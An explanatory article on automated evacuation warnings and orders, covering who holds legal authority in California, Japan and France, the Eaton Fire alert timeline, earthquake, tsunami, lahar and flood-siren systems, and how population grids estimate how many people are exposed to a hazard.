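# Should software be allowed to order the public to evacuate? Automated evacuation orders and human authority

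## Who may order an evacuation, and how the order reaches people

An evacuation order is an official instruction to leave a named area now, because a fire, flood, wave or toxic cloud may kill the people who stay. In most countries a named public official gives it, such as a sheriff, a mayor or a prefect. Software already detects hazards, estimates how many people are in danger and drafts the message, and some systems warn the public without anyone approving the text. Whether software should also give the order depends partly on what an order is in law, and on how many people handle it before anyone leaves home.

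### Warnings, orders and sheltering in place

California standardized its evacuation terms after the wildfires of 2017 and 2018, during which local governments confused residents by using different words for the same instructions. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) agreed on a list of terms with police and fire representatives and published it in its *Evacuation Guidelines*.

An evacuation warning means a potential threat to life or property. People should get ready, and anyone who needs extra time, or has pets or livestock, should leave right away. An evacuation order means an immediate threat to life. It is "a lawful order to leave now", and the area closes to the public. A shelter-in-place order tells people to go indoors, shut and lock doors and windows, and look after themselves until they hear more. It suits dangers that make leaving riskier than staying inside, such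 as a chemical release.

These instructions differ considerably in legal force. A warning is not binding, according to Cal OES's *Evacuation Warnings vs. Evacuation Orders*, and Cal OES's definition of sheltering in place includes no closure or legal duty. Only an order is backed by law. Section 409.5 of the state Penal Code, reprinted in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), allows officers to close a disaster area. An unauthorised person who knowingly enters the closed area and then wilfully remains after notice to leave commits a misdemeanour. Shouse Law, a law firm, puts the maximum penalty at six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

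A "mandatory evacuation" order in California is weaker than the name suggests. Read literally, the offence requires both entering and remaining, so a resident who never left the house does not obviously commit it. Officers also have no clear power to remove that resident by force. The state's statutes mention "reasonable force" only in the law on avalanches, according to CDC's *California Mass Evacuation Laws*, a survey by public health lawyers. In practice, officers can usually do little about people who stay, but they can stop people from coming back and charge those who do.

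### Who holds the power

Section 409.5 lists the officials who may close an area: highway patrol officers, police, sheriff's deputies, marshals, certain state forestry, parks and wildlife officers, and supervising lifeguards. A local health officer may also do so when the danger is to public health. In *Opinion No. 84-802*, California's attorney general and his deputy (Van de Kamp and Lilyquist, 1984) considered the limits of this power after an earthquake and concluded that officers may restrict entry only while a threat exists, "as reasonably determined on a case-by-case basis". They added that a closure that is reasonable the day after an earthquake may be unreasonable a week later, so their reading assumes that somebody checks the current facts.

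The list omits city and county fire commanders, who often lead evacuations even though on paper they advise and law enforcement closes the area. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, Sheriff Robert Luna said that firefighters typically take the lead because they are "the experts", according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. The supervisors of Los Angeles County, which has ten million people, hired the consulting firm McChrystal Group to review the alerts. Its *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) called the county policies in place during the fires "unclear and contradictory" on who decides about warnings and orders. The review recommended rewriting the county code to settle the matter, according to the county's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*.

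In Japan, the authority lies more clearly with one official, the mayor. Under Article 60 of the Basic Act on Disaster Management, in the English version from Japanese Law Translation, the mayor of a municipality may instruct residents to evacuate when a disaster has occurred or is likely. If leaving would itself endanger them, the mayor may instead tell them to climb to higher ground, enter a sturdy building nearby or move away from windows, which is Japan's counterpart to sheltering in place. Police and coast guard officers may give these instructions when the mayor cannot or asks them to, and the prefectural governor takes over when a disaster has left the municipality unable to function. National agencies must advise a mayor who asks, but the mayor still makes the decision.

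Neither instruction carries a penalty. To compel people, a mayor must declare a restricted area under a separate power in Article 63. Anyone who defies an order to leave that area faces a fine of up to 100,000 yen or a short detention under Article 116. In 2021 Parliament merged the evacuation "advisory" that mayors could issue with the stronger "instruction". Many people had waited through the advisory, and the public had not fully grasped the difference, according to the Cabinet Office notice reproduced as DINF's *Bill for the Partial Revision of the Basic Act on Disaster Management*.

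In France, too, responsibility starts with the mayor. When danger is grave or imminent, article L2212-4 of the General Code of Local Authorities requires the mayor to order whatever safety measures the circumstances demand and to urgently inform the prefect, the state's representative in the département. When a disaster becomes too big for one commune, the prefect takes charge under article L742-2 of the Internal Security Code. A person who disobeys such an order risks a minor fine.

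### One order, from detection to departure

An evacuation order goes through eight stages: detection of the hazard, a forecast of its path, the choice of zones, the decision, the wording, the transmission, receipt by the public, and departure. The order for the west side of Altadena, a community in the foothills north of Los Angeles, shows how these stages fit together and which take the most time. This account follows the reconstruction that the consultancy Citygate Associates prepared for the county, *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026).

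The Eaton Fire broke out in steep mountains above the town on the evening of 7 January 2025. It was detected quickly, and the county's emergency office sent a first advisory to twelve zones at about 6:48 p.m., according to Los Angeles County. Tracking the fire's spread was much harder because high winds had grounded every aircraft, so commanders relied on what crews could see from the ground in the dark.

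The forecast relied largely on experience. By 8 p.m. commanders had issued orders and warnings for areas up to the east side of Lake Avenue, a long north–south street, and they believed this left a large buffer to the west of the fire's origin. Lake Avenue was a zone boundary because planners had drawn the zones before the fire, along major streets and natural landmarks. Commanders sometimes warned the zones next to an evacuated one, but no policy required it.

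At about 2:18 a.m. commanders learned that the fire was spreading into northwestern Altadena and decided to expand the evacuation. The emergency office's representative at the command post relayed the new zones to the county's operations centre at about 3:00, and staff there issued the orders by 3:25. The whole process took about 67 minutes, and about 42 of those passed before the operations centre had the list of zones. The remaining 25 minutes or so is consistent with McChrystal's estimate, reported in International Fire and Safety Journal's *Five lessons from the Los Angeles wildfire report on emergency alerts*, that issuing an order took 20 to 30 minutes.

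The order reached people unevenly. Power cuts had knocked out some cell towers and heavy smoke weakened signals, according to LAist's *LA County report on Eaton and Palisades fires finds failings*. For some households in west Altadena, the order came after the fire had arrived. Dispatchers had logged at least 14 reports of fire there before the order went out, according to ArcaMax, although the main fire front did not cross Lake Avenue until around 5:13 a.m., nearly two hours after the order.

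The two consultancies have disagreed about whether the decision itself came late. McChrystal's original review described an hours-long gap between a suggestion to evacuate west of Lake Avenue and the alert. Citygate concluded that the phone calls and texts in question, made between 11:24 and 11:32 p.m., concerned Sierra Madre, at the other end of the fire. McChrystal Group's *Amendment to After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) then took up the messages. The texts support Citygate's account, though the fire department whose conduct was at issue had requested Citygate's investigation. The 67 minutes came after the decision, so this disagreement does not affect them.

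### How the message travels

The widest channel in the United States is the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) operates. To send emergency messages through it, a county, city, state or tribe must apply to FEMA to become an alerting authority and buy compatible software. Not every local government has done so. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) cites a 2020 federal audit in which 70% of the population lived under a local authority with access. Elsewhere, local officials may have to ask the state to send the alert for them, which takes time.

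In an emergency, an official writes the message in software that puts it into a standard format, the Common Alerting Protocol. IPAWS authenticates the sender, checks the format, and passes the message to radio and television stations, weather radio, internet services and mobile networks. It does not check whether the danger is real or whether a sensible person has thought about it. FEMA leaves that to local governments, and the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that no federal policy tells local officials when to send an alert or what it should contain. FEMA does expect alerting authorities to send a test message every month, but this tests only whether they can send one. FEMA states on its *Alerting Authorities* page that it will not evaluate any added wording or the use of a target polygon.

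Each alert carries a target area that determines who receives it, either a polygon on the map or a list of county codes, according to *What is IPAWS* by the software vendor NotePage. In Los Angeles, staff pick from zones that planners drew beforehand. Cell towers then broadcast a wireless emergency alert to every compatible phone in the area. People don't have to sign up and the sender doesn't need their phone numbers, so the alert reaches tourists as well as residents. Owners can switch off local alerts, but not a nationwide alert from the president. Because a tower's signal may spread for miles, newer phones compare their own position with the polygon and show the alert only if they are inside it. Federal rules require carriers to cover the whole target area and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile. When the location data fails, the alert can go much further, as happened in January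 2025 when an order for one part of Los Angeles County went to the whole county.

Opt-in services such as CodeRED instead call, text or email only the residents who have registered. Officials like these services because they give more control over a message's timing, content and audience. *Paradise Revisited* (Graham, 2026) describes how CodeRED performed in Paradise, California, in November 2018, when a wildfire killed 85 people in and around the town. County officials began sending warnings and orders over CodeRED at 7:57 a.m., thirteen minutes after the fire reached the town. About a third of residents had registered, and up to 60% of the alerts to registered users failed to connect, so the service may have reached as few as 13% of residents. The county later bought a more advanced opt-in platform, but by January 2026 it had registered only about a quarter as many users as CodeRED had.

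Paradise also shows that an order can reach people and still fail to get them out. More than three-quarters of the dead were over 65 or had disabilities, and 73 of them died in their homes. Some probably never heard a warning, and others may have heard one but had no way to act on it.

### False alarms, missed events and lead time

A false alarm is an order or warning about a danger that does not arrive, or one sent to people it does not concern. In 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency sent an alert about an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. There was no missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

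A missed event is a danger that arrives with no order, or with one too late to act on. In September 2024, the weather service warned almost a day ahead that Hurricane Helene would bring historic flooding to the mountains of western North Carolina. Yancey County sent no IPAWS alert to the people along its rivers, and eleven died there. One kind of error can lead to the other. Jeff Howell, the county's emergency manager, told ProPublica that he was reluctant to send another alert because an earlier one had spilled into a neighbouring county and into Tennessee, and had drawn an angry phone call.

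Lead time, the time between the order and the arrival of the danger, can be very short or even negative. The Japan Meteorological Agency forecasts tsunamis by looking up each earthquake in a database of precomputed simulations. When an earthquake struck off Japan's Yamagata coast at 13:22 UTC on 18 June 2019, the agency issued an advisory at 13:24, and the first wave reached the shore at 13:27, according to its *National Report*. That wave was harmless, about 11 centimetres at its highest. In January 2022, the eruption of the Tonga volcano produced waves by a mechanism the database did not cover. The highest wave recorded in Japan, 134 centimetres at Amami, came at 14:56 UTC, and the agency issued its warning 19 minutes later, at 15:15.

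In Japan, the agency issues tsunami forecasts, but the mayor orders the evacuation. On the Yamagata coast in 2019, a mayor who waited for the advisory would have had three minutes to read it, choose the districts, decide, and write and send the instruction, and residents would have needed part of that time to reach high ground. Los Angeles County needed 67 minutes just to write and send an instruction. Computers already do most of the work of detecting and forecasting tsunamis, and residents will always decide for themselves whether to leave. The dispute is over which of the stages in between a machine may carry out alone.

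## What it means for a system to issue an order

A machine can carry out a stage of an evacuation order alone in different senses, depending on how much a person has to do before the message goes out and how much of the decision the machine makes. In Los Angeles County, cell towers broadcast an alert to thousands of phones without anyone approving each delivery, but no one would call that a machine ordering an evacuation. A tower on a Texas riverbank that blares "Run to higher ground" when water reaches its base comes much closer to doing so.

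### Five degrees of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, published a ten-step scale for how work is divided between a person and a computer. It runs from a person who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that the level of automation can differ between parts of the same task. They split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate any of these and leave the others to people.

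For evacuation orders five degrees are enough. The table applies them to the order for west Altadena.

| Degree | What software would have done in Altadena | If nobody had responded |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Put the dispatchers' reports of fire west of Lake Avenue on a map | No order |
| Recommends | Advised commanders to evacuate the western zones | No order |
| Prepares | Written the order for those zones and held it for approval | No order |
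| Issues unless stopped | Sent the order after, say, five minutes if no one cancelled it | The order goes out |
| Issues alone | Sent the order at once | The order goes out |

The right-hand column matters most. When software only informs, recommends or prepares, an official who is asleep, busy or unsure can cause a missed event. When software issues orders unless somebody stops it, the same official lets an order through, whether it is right or wrong. Human sign-off means that no order goes out until an authorised person approves it. It therefore allows software to prepare orders but rules out everything further down the table, including the five-minute delay, which is a veto window.

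Sheridan and Verplank divided the top of their scale more finely, according to whether the computer reports afterwards what it has done. Reporting matters even for a public alert that everyone nearby hears, because rescuers and traffic police also need to know that people are on the move.

### Relays, thresholds and judgement

People use the word "automatic" for machines that play very different roles in a decision. Some only relay an order that a person has decided to issue, sending it to the public without further approval, as the cell towers did in Altadena.

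Other systems activate when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, such as a certain water level on a gauge. Officials can choose the level beforehand, and anyone can check afterwards whether the water reached it. If officials have pre-authorised an evacuation order at that level, they have already decided to issue it, for a case they could describe in a sentence.

When an evacuation depends on a model's judgement, nobody can specify beforehand the exact circumstances that will trigger it. Suppose software combines wind readings, satellite images, emergency calls and traffic data, and identifies six zones to evacuate. The official who authorised the software approved its method without knowing which neighbourhoods it would evacuate or on what evidence.

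All of these can be automated to the same degree. A float switch wired to a siren issues its message on its own, and so would the six-zone model, but the official who approves the float switch knows far more about what she has agreed to than one who approves the model.

Thresholds are also not fully separate from judgement, because a threshold can apply to a model's output. In the rule "Evacuate when the estimated chance of fire reaching the zone passes 30%", an official can choose the fixed number, but nearly all the difficulty is in the estimate. To understand a system that uses a fixed threshold, one has to know what quantity the threshold applies to and how that quantity is determined.

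### Earthquake alerts

Earthquake early warning systems issue an alert when an estimate crosses a fixed threshold. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs one, ShakeAlert, for California, Oregon and Washington. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves ahead of the slower ones that do most of the damage. Sensors near the source pick up the fast waves, and software estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, then how hard the ground will shake in the surrounding area. USGS's *Phase 1 Technical Implementation Plan* (2025) proposes to extend to Alaska a design in which one layer of software makes these estimates and a separate layer decides whether to alert. The software updates both the estimates and the alerts as the earthquake grows.

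Alert thresholds differ by channel, according to USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning on Your Cell Phone* (2026). A wireless emergency alert requires an estimated magnitude of at least 5.0 and goes to places expected to feel at least light shaking. Alerts from the MyShake app and from phones' operating systems start at magnitude 4.5. MyShake and Android phones also alert people expected to feel only weak shaking.

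The first alert can go out on about one second of data, as a member of the system's scientific team explained in ABC7's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake*. An earthquake north of Indio, in southern California, on 19 January 2026 shows how acting this quickly can lead to error. The first message went out 5.9 seconds after the earthquake began, according to USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2026). By then the shaking had spread 21 kilometres, so Indio, 19 kilometres away, got practically no warning. The software first estimated a magnitude of 5.6 and settled on 5.1. Both were above 5.0, so the wireless emergency alert went out. The system followed its rule, but the actual magnitude was 4.6, a full magnitude below the first estimate.

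Indio did feel light shaking, so this was not a false alarm. But USGS acknowledged in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) that ShakeAlert sent alerts in December 2025 for a Nevada earthquake that never happened. Between October 2019 and September 2023, the system sent 41 public alerts and missed 12 earthquakes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025). Wireless emergency alerts often arrived after the shaking had started.

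Human sign-off makes no sense for an earthquake alert, because the time an official needed to read the estimate would use up the whole warning. The alert is a warning with advice to drop, take cover and hold on until the shaking stops. It is not an evacuation order, since nobody closes an area or charges people who stay on their feet. It does come from a public body, USGS, which FEMA has authorized to alert the public over FEMA's national system.

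The same USGS card advises people on the coast to go to high ground if they feel shaking or get an alert, since a tsunami may follow. An alert that no person approved can therefore lead someone on an Oregon beach to evacuate, even though no official has ordered it.

Google runs a similar service that uses Android phones as sensors. *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception* (2026) describes a case in which the first alert went out about 7 seconds after the earthquake began. Seven seconds later, the system had greatly enlarged the alert area because its magnitude estimate had grown. For a 2025 earthquake near Marmara Ereglisi, in Turkey, *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026) reports 90% correct alerts, 9% missed and 1% false. Google has no public authority to order an evacuation, so its alerts are purely advice, although they reached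 millions of people. But both systems choose which places to alert, which was a large part of what commanders had to do in Altadena, and they do so without anyone's approval.

### Japan's loudspeakers

J-Alert, Japan's national warning system, is mainly a relay. The Cabinet Secretariat supplies news of missiles and attacks, and the Japan Meteorological Agency supplies tsunami and earthquake warnings. The diagram in the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *全国瞬時警報システム（Jアラート）とは* shows that agency forwarding them by satellite and land line to a receiver in each municipality. The receiver then switches on street loudspeakers and home radio sets without anyone in the town hall having to press anything. Inagi City's *National Instantaneous Warning System (J-Alert)* (2026) lists four national tests a year of this chain, from the government's transmitter to the loudspeakers in this Tokyo suburb.

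The relay sometimes starts with a rule set in advance rather than a person's assessment of a particular danger. An earthquake alert depends on whether the estimated intensity reaches "5 lower" on the Japanese scale. For tsunamis, the Japan Meteorological Agency issues a tsunami warning if it forecasts a wave of more than one metre, and a major tsunami warning if it forecasts one of more than three metres. Working out the exact size of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more takes too long, so the agency first assumes a preset maximum magnitude and describes the expected wave as "huge" or "high" instead of giving its height in metres. The agency therefore decided before any particular earthquake to err towards too much warning.

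The mayor's evacuation instruction is a separate act from the automatic J-Alert broadcast. In 2012 Chiba Prefecture, near Tokyo, drew up model announcements for its municipalities, *津波情報等に関する広報文例（ひな形）*, which set out the sequence. The J-Alert broadcast comes first, followed by the municipality's own announcement of the tsunami warning, the evacuation instruction, and then news of which shelters have opened. The same loudspeakers can therefore sound repeatedly before the mayor has told anyone to leave.

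After an earthquake off Kamchatka, in the Russian far east, led to tsunami warnings in Japan in July 2025, the government surveyed the municipalities under a warning or an advisory. Some had issued their evacuation instructions late, and others had never set criteria for issuing one or marked out the area it would cover, according to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's notice to the prefectures, *「指定緊急避難場所の指定に関する手引き」及び「市町村における津波避難計画策定指針」の改定について* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *避難情報等について* (2026) summarises national guidance that offers sample criteria for municipalities to adopt, but the guidance is for reference only, and the municipality still has to issue the instruction.

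Under Japanese law, J-Alert gives a warning and the mayor gives the order. For a resident, the difference is slight. The fire agency's own diagram shows an outdoor loudspeaker broadcasting "Please evacuate". Ignoring an evacuation instruction carries no penalty, so a resident who ignores the mayor runs no greater legal risk than one who ignores the loudspeaker. But the mayor's instruction comes from a named official who has looked, or should have looked, at the town's own situation.

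### Mudflows from Mount Rainier

At Mount Rainier, a volcano in Washington State, the roles are nearly the reverse. Machines detect the danger and people pass the warning on. More than 90,000 people live where a lahar, a fast flow of mud and debris, could reach. Ground sensors pick up the vibrations of a passing flow, and tripwires break when it hits them. According to USGS, computers analyse these signals continuously and, when they detect a lahar, alert a state centre and a county centre, both staffed day and night. The staff then start the public warning by siren, television, radio and other channels. *The Mount Rainier Lahar Detection System, 1998-present*, a history of the system, lists this division of labour as the one thing that has not changed since 1998.

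A person has some time to act, but not much. A large lahar would reach the nearest small towns in 10 to 15 minutes and the larger metropolitan area in 50 to 60, according to EarthScope's *The Rainier volcanic hazards detection system has been growing*. The original equipment transmitted data only every two minutes and needed signals from more than one interval, so it took at least four minutes to report a flow, as USGS seismologist Seth Moran explained at a scientific meeting covered in the Seismological Society of America's *Lahar Detection System Upgraded for Mount Rainier* (2024). The newer stations transmit continuously, so engineers have gained several minutes without removing people from the process.

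How much those people decide is less clear. The Seismological Society of America writes that the centres use the detection report to "decide on and deliver a warning". USGS writes that they "initiate" the warning, which is meant to set off "immediate, preplanned" action. If duty staff weigh the report against other evidence and sometimes withhold the warning, the software only recommends and a person decides. If they always send the warning, the software has in practice made the decision and the staff only pass it on. No large lahar has tested this, because the last one came down the mountain around 1500.

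In either case, people have much more to do after this warning than after an earthquake alert. Those in the valleys are to leave at once by routes the county has marked out, in some places on foot because traffic may block the roads. USGS calls the sirens' messages "evacuation alerts", which could mean either warnings or orders.

### Sirens set off by rising water

The simplest machines act with the least human involvement. In July 2025 a flood on the Guadalupe River in central Texas killed more than 100 people, many of them asleep in camps and RV parks. Ian Cunningham, an airline pilot who lived in the region, then founded a company, River Sentry, to put warning towers along the banks. He told KSAT (2025), a San Antonio television station, that he wanted the towers to sound "only during a very significant flood event". KSAT, which saw the system, reported that when water reaches a detector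 in the tower's base, lights and a siren come on and a recorded voice orders people to run to higher ground. By July 2026 the company had installed 104 sirens, according to *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (Keller and Boone, 2026).

The river flooded again that month. Six towers near the town of Ingram sounded, woke people and prompted the "immediate evacuation" of a campground, according to the company's post in Axios' *Sirens put to work as Texas Hill Country again slammed with floods* (2026). The county's dispatchers learned of it "soon after". The company was describing its own product, and the state's governor said one siren in the area had not gone off immediately. Even so, this seems to be a real case in which a machine emptied a place without anyone's approval and the public authorities found out later.

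River Sentry issues its message automatically when a threshold is met. The threshold hardly requires any estimation, because the detector only checks for water at the foot of the tower. This certainty reduces lead time, since the detector responds only when the flood has arrived. Although the message is forceful, it comes from a private company's equipment on private land, and it does not close any road or create any offence.

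In Comfort, a small town further down the river, a sensor in Cypress Creek sets off a siren when the water reaches a certain level, and firefighters can also sound it by hand, according to Lauer (2025) in *How a small Texas town prepared for the worst*. *Texas Town Spared by Deadly Floods Had One Lifesaving Advantage* reports that the town prefers to sound the siren by hand once its own people have seen dangerous water.

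On 4 July 2025, the county ordered people near the Guadalupe River to evacuate at around 8 a.m. Firefighters in Comfort sounded the sirens by hand at 10:52, seven minutes after the river crested, according to KSAT's *Comfort's decision to install sirens credited with saving lives*. Daniel Morales, the assistant fire chief, still credits the sirens with saving lives as a last call to people who had stayed. An automatic trigger might not have done better, because the sensor was in the creek, which was low after months of drought, and the flood came down the Guadalupe.

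Texas now requires sirens in the flood-prone parts of 30 counties and lets each community decide whether to automate them. According to the *Flash Flood Warning Siren Guide* (2026) from the Texas Water Development Board, the state agency in charge, automatic activation saves time, especially at night and on holidays, but false alarms may be more frequent without a person's review. The guide recommends waiting for two separate triggers unless lives are plainly in danger, and it requires that authorised staff always be able to sound a siren by hand. Its sample policy suspends automatic activation after three false alarms in twelve months. In Kerr County, a weather service warning, a water or rainfall reading, or a person can set off the new public sirens, according to the Upper Guadalupe River Authority's *Flood Warning System Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

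### When the message is "move to higher ground now"

So far, the law has in each case treated the machine's message as a warning or advice, and any order as coming from a person. Texas law writes this distinction into its definition of a siren, which is a device to "encourage" people to seek shelter or move to higher ground. People beside a rising river in the dark may not notice the difference.

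Comfort shows how small the difference between repeating an order and issuing one can be. At 10:52 that morning, the siren's long, flat tone repeated an order the county had given nearly three hours earlier. If the creek sensor had set off the siren on another night, with no order in force, residents would have heard the same tone. They couldn't have known whether an official had ordered them to leave, and it would have been foolish to wait and find out.

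Urgent wording doesn't guarantee that people will act, though. On the night of the 2025 flood, National Weather Service forecasters wrote and sent several alerts to phones in Kerr County, some with the words "Move to higher ground now". These were warnings; the weather service does not order evacuations. Raymond Howard, a city councillor in Ingram, told The Texas Tribune that he ignored the first because such alerts came "periodically". He got up and checked the radar after the second, and left after the third, when he saw water in the road. Official instructions don't guarantee action either. In July 2026, Comfort's firefighters sounded their sirens twice, about an hour apart, because people were "just lingering", Morales said (Keller and Boone).

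For a resident with only minutes to escape a flood, an order differs little from urgent advice. Both call for the same action, and the danger of staying is the flood either way. The difference lies in what happens around the resident and afterwards. A Californian evacuation order closes the area, sometimes for days, and somebody has to keep checking whether the threat still justifies the closure. A recording that plays when water touches a sensor involves neither the closure nor the checking.

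Whether a message is called an order therefore matters more as the evacuation gets longer and larger. A camper who runs up a riverbank because of a false alarm loses an hour's sleep, and an automatic message can prompt that without having the force of law. Emptying half a city by road requires police at junctions, open shelters and someone to decide when people may go home. If software issued the order, it would trigger all of this.

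### Whether any government has handed this power to a model

None of the systems described here lets a model issue a legally binding evacuation order, and no government is known to allow it. These are only a handful of systems in a few countries, so such a case may exist elsewhere. But the laws of California, Japan and France all give the power to order evacuations to holders of particular offices, and none of the provisions described earlier mentions software.

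ShakeAlert comes closest to automated evacuation orders in its use of a model. It is a government agency's software that sends alerts based on its own estimates without a person's approval, but those alerts are not binding orders. Texas's siren guidance comes closest to letting software issue the order itself. TWDB allows a community to activate its sirens automatically, and suggests voice messages "signaling mandatory evacuation" and links that send alerts to phones at the same moment. If a county adopted all these suggestions, a river gauge could trigger the broadcast of a mandatory evacuation while every official was asleep.

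The county could reasonably say that it, not the gauge, gave the order months before, when it approved a plan requiring residents of certain streets to leave once the river passes a certain height. TWDB requires each plan to name who is responsible for authorising activation, which supports this reading. The county's argument would be much weaker if it replaced the gauge with a model that drew its own evacuation area, because nobody at the county would have chosen those streets.

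## How software estimates the number of people in danger

A model that drew its own evacuation area would usually also have to estimate how many people were inside it. Officials use this exposure estimate to decide how many buses and shelter beds to send, which places to deal with first, and whether the danger justifies emptying a town. Software calculates it from a population grid, a map that divides land into small cells and estimates the number of people in each. The software lays the outline of the hazard over the grid and adds up the estimates for the cells inside.

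Emergency agencies already rely on such grids. USGS uses LandScan, a grid from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in its system for estimating the impact of earthquakes. WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, reports that the UN has used its grids to estimate how many people disasters affect (WorldPop, 2025). The European Commission's Joint Research Centre makes a third grid, GHS-POP, as part of a mapping project that supplies the EU's emergency service.

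These organisations took census totals for areas much larger than a cell and estimated how many of the people counted there were in each cell.

### Spreading a census over a map

The first step is to collect population counts and boundaries for the smallest districts available. The counts are often old, so the next step is to adjust them to the year needed. WorldPop's *Global Demographic Data* (2025) describes how the group took counts from around 2010 and around 2020, projected them forward to 2030, and scaled the results to match the UN's total for each country.

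The next step is to spread each district's people over its cells. The simplest way is by area, which produces what the LandScan team calls a "peanut butter smear", in which every cell gets the same share whether it contains a housing estate or a wood.

Dasymetric mapping avoids the smear by giving each cell a weight that reflects how likely people are to be there. The calculation, as Lebakula, Sims and colleagues (2025) set it out in *LandScan Global 30 Arcsecond Annual Global Gridded Population Datasets*, is short:

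people in the cell = people in the district × (weight of the cell ÷ sum of the weights of all the district's cells)

The three makers choose their weights differently. For GHS-POP, the Joint Research Centre uses the volume of the buildings in each cell and accounts for which ones are not homes (Schiavina, Freire and colleagues, 2026, *GHS-POP R2023A*). WorldPop trains a machine learning model on census districts, where the population density is known, to predict density from buildings, roads, slope, land cover and lights at night. It then uses the model's prediction for each cell as the weight. Only cells with mapped buildings receive any people.

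Oak Ridge also works from building maps, but its staff compare the results with satellite images and correct them by hand. In Azerbaijan, they reduced the weights for the empty buildings of a ghost city near Aghdam. In an African desert, they found that image-recognition software had labelled a rock as a building and the model had assigned people to it. Because the district's total is fixed, an error like this also lowers the estimates for real settlements elsewhere in the district.

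WorldPop writes that the amount of data makes it "impossible to check every grid square estimate", and asks users to report errors.

### Residents and people present

A census records where people live, which is a fair guide to where they are at three in the morning but a poor one at noon. WorldPop and GHS-POP both count people where they live. *Advances on the Global Human Settlement Layer* (Pesaresi, Schiavina and colleagues, 2024) gives the Joint Research Centre's definition of residence as the place where people usually sleep, even while they are away on holiday, at work, in hospital or on a pilgrimage. GHS-POP therefore counts a family camping beside a river at its home address.

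LandScan Global estimates how many people are present in each area, averaged over 24 hours. Oak Ridge calls these people "unwarned", meaning they are going about an ordinary day and have not yet heard of any danger. For the United States, Oak Ridge also makes separate day and night grids.

| Grid | Cell size | Who appears in a cell |
|---|---|---|
| LandScan Global | About 1 km | People present, averaged over 24 hours |
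| LandScan USA | About 100 m | People present, by day and by night |
| WorldPop Global 2 | About 100 m | Residents |
| GHS-POP | 100 m | Residents |

The cell sizes are for the most detailed version of each grid. Where the makers give sizes in degrees, the distances are those at the equator. Oak Ridge has also released *LandScan Mosaic Annual Global Ambient Population Time Series* (2026), a worldwide grid of the number of people present, with cells of about 100 m.

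To adjust for the time of day, Oak Ridge's more detailed models multiply each building's floor area by a typical number of people per thousand square feet for that kind of building at that hour. For example, a hypothetical 20,000-square-foot office might hold three people per thousand square feet during ten working hours and 0.1 for the rest of the day. The model would put 60 people there by day and 2 by night. The 24-hour average, about 26, would be wrong at every hour. An average suits planners who don't know when a disaster will strike, but the separate figures are more useful to software deciding whether to order an evacuation, because the time is known.

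The method also requires each building's use and number of floors, but this information is missing in many countries. *LandScan mosaic enables high-resolution gridded population estimates with explicit uncertainty* (Adams, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the older Oak Ridge model treats an unlabelled building as a home with one or two floors, so an unlabelled hospital would count as a house. The user sees a single number in each cell and can't tell whether it comes from a survey or from this assumption.

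Their newer method uses a building's shape and surroundings to estimate the probability of each possible use and number of floors. It then draws from these probabilities many times and reports a low, a middle and a high figure for the number of people in the building. To get the low figure for a cell, the team adds up the low figures for all its buildings. This usually makes the range too wide, because buildings that hold more people than expected partly offset those that hold fewer. Still, an official can see from a range of 400 to 1,900 that the estimate is uncertain, which a single figure of 1,100 would not show.

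### An invented example

Suppose a census area has 6,000 residents in 2,400 homes, or 2.5 people per home. Forecasters expect a flood to cover a strip along the river. The strip takes up 25% of the land but contains 900 of the homes, because the town grew up beside the water. A camp on the bank also has 700 visitors, whom the census recorded elsewhere.

| Method | Calculation | Exposure estimate |
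|---|---|---|
| Spread by area | 25% of 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Spread by homes | 900 × 2.5 | 2,250 |
| Spread by homes, then add the camp | 2,250 + 700 | 2,950 |

The first estimate is about half the last, although all three use the same flood, town and census. Even 2,950 is right only if the riverside homes hold as many people as the others and everyone is at home. If 1,000 of the riverside residents work in another town, the number of people in danger on a weekday afternoon is 1,950. If the riverside homes are mostly retirement cottages with 1.5 people each, 1,350 people live there, and spreading the population by area would have given a closer estimate than spreading it by homes.

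These differences matter if officials let software act on the number. Under a rule that allowed an automatic order only where more than 2,000 people were in danger, the town would get an order if the software spread people by homes but not if it spread them by area. Whoever picks the grid therefore helps decide whether the order goes out, perhaps without realising it.

Wrongly estimating that an area is empty is more dangerous than underestimating how many people are there. WorldPop puts people only in cells with mapped buildings, so it can show a field full of tents as empty. An alerting system programmed to skip empty cells, to spare people needless alarms, could then skip a camp. Riverside camps were among the places where people died in the Texas flood of July 2025. Sending a wireless alert doesn't require a headcount, but a bad estimate does harm earlier, when a person or a program decides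 whether and where to send the alert.

### What phones add, and whom they leave out

Software could have found at least some of the campers from phone location data. Mobile networks record which tower each phone is using, which gives a rough position for everyone whose phone is on. Some apps collect much more exact positions from the smaller group of people who have allowed it. A company can count the phones in either kind of data by place and hour, then scale up the counts to estimate the number of people.

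Phone signals can show where people are now, which a population grid cannot. They can show that a festival has filled a valley or that a ski resort is empty in May. During an evacuation they can also show that people are leaving, while the grid's count stays the same. WorldPop lists phone signals among the data it works with, but its global grid does not account for seasonal movement.

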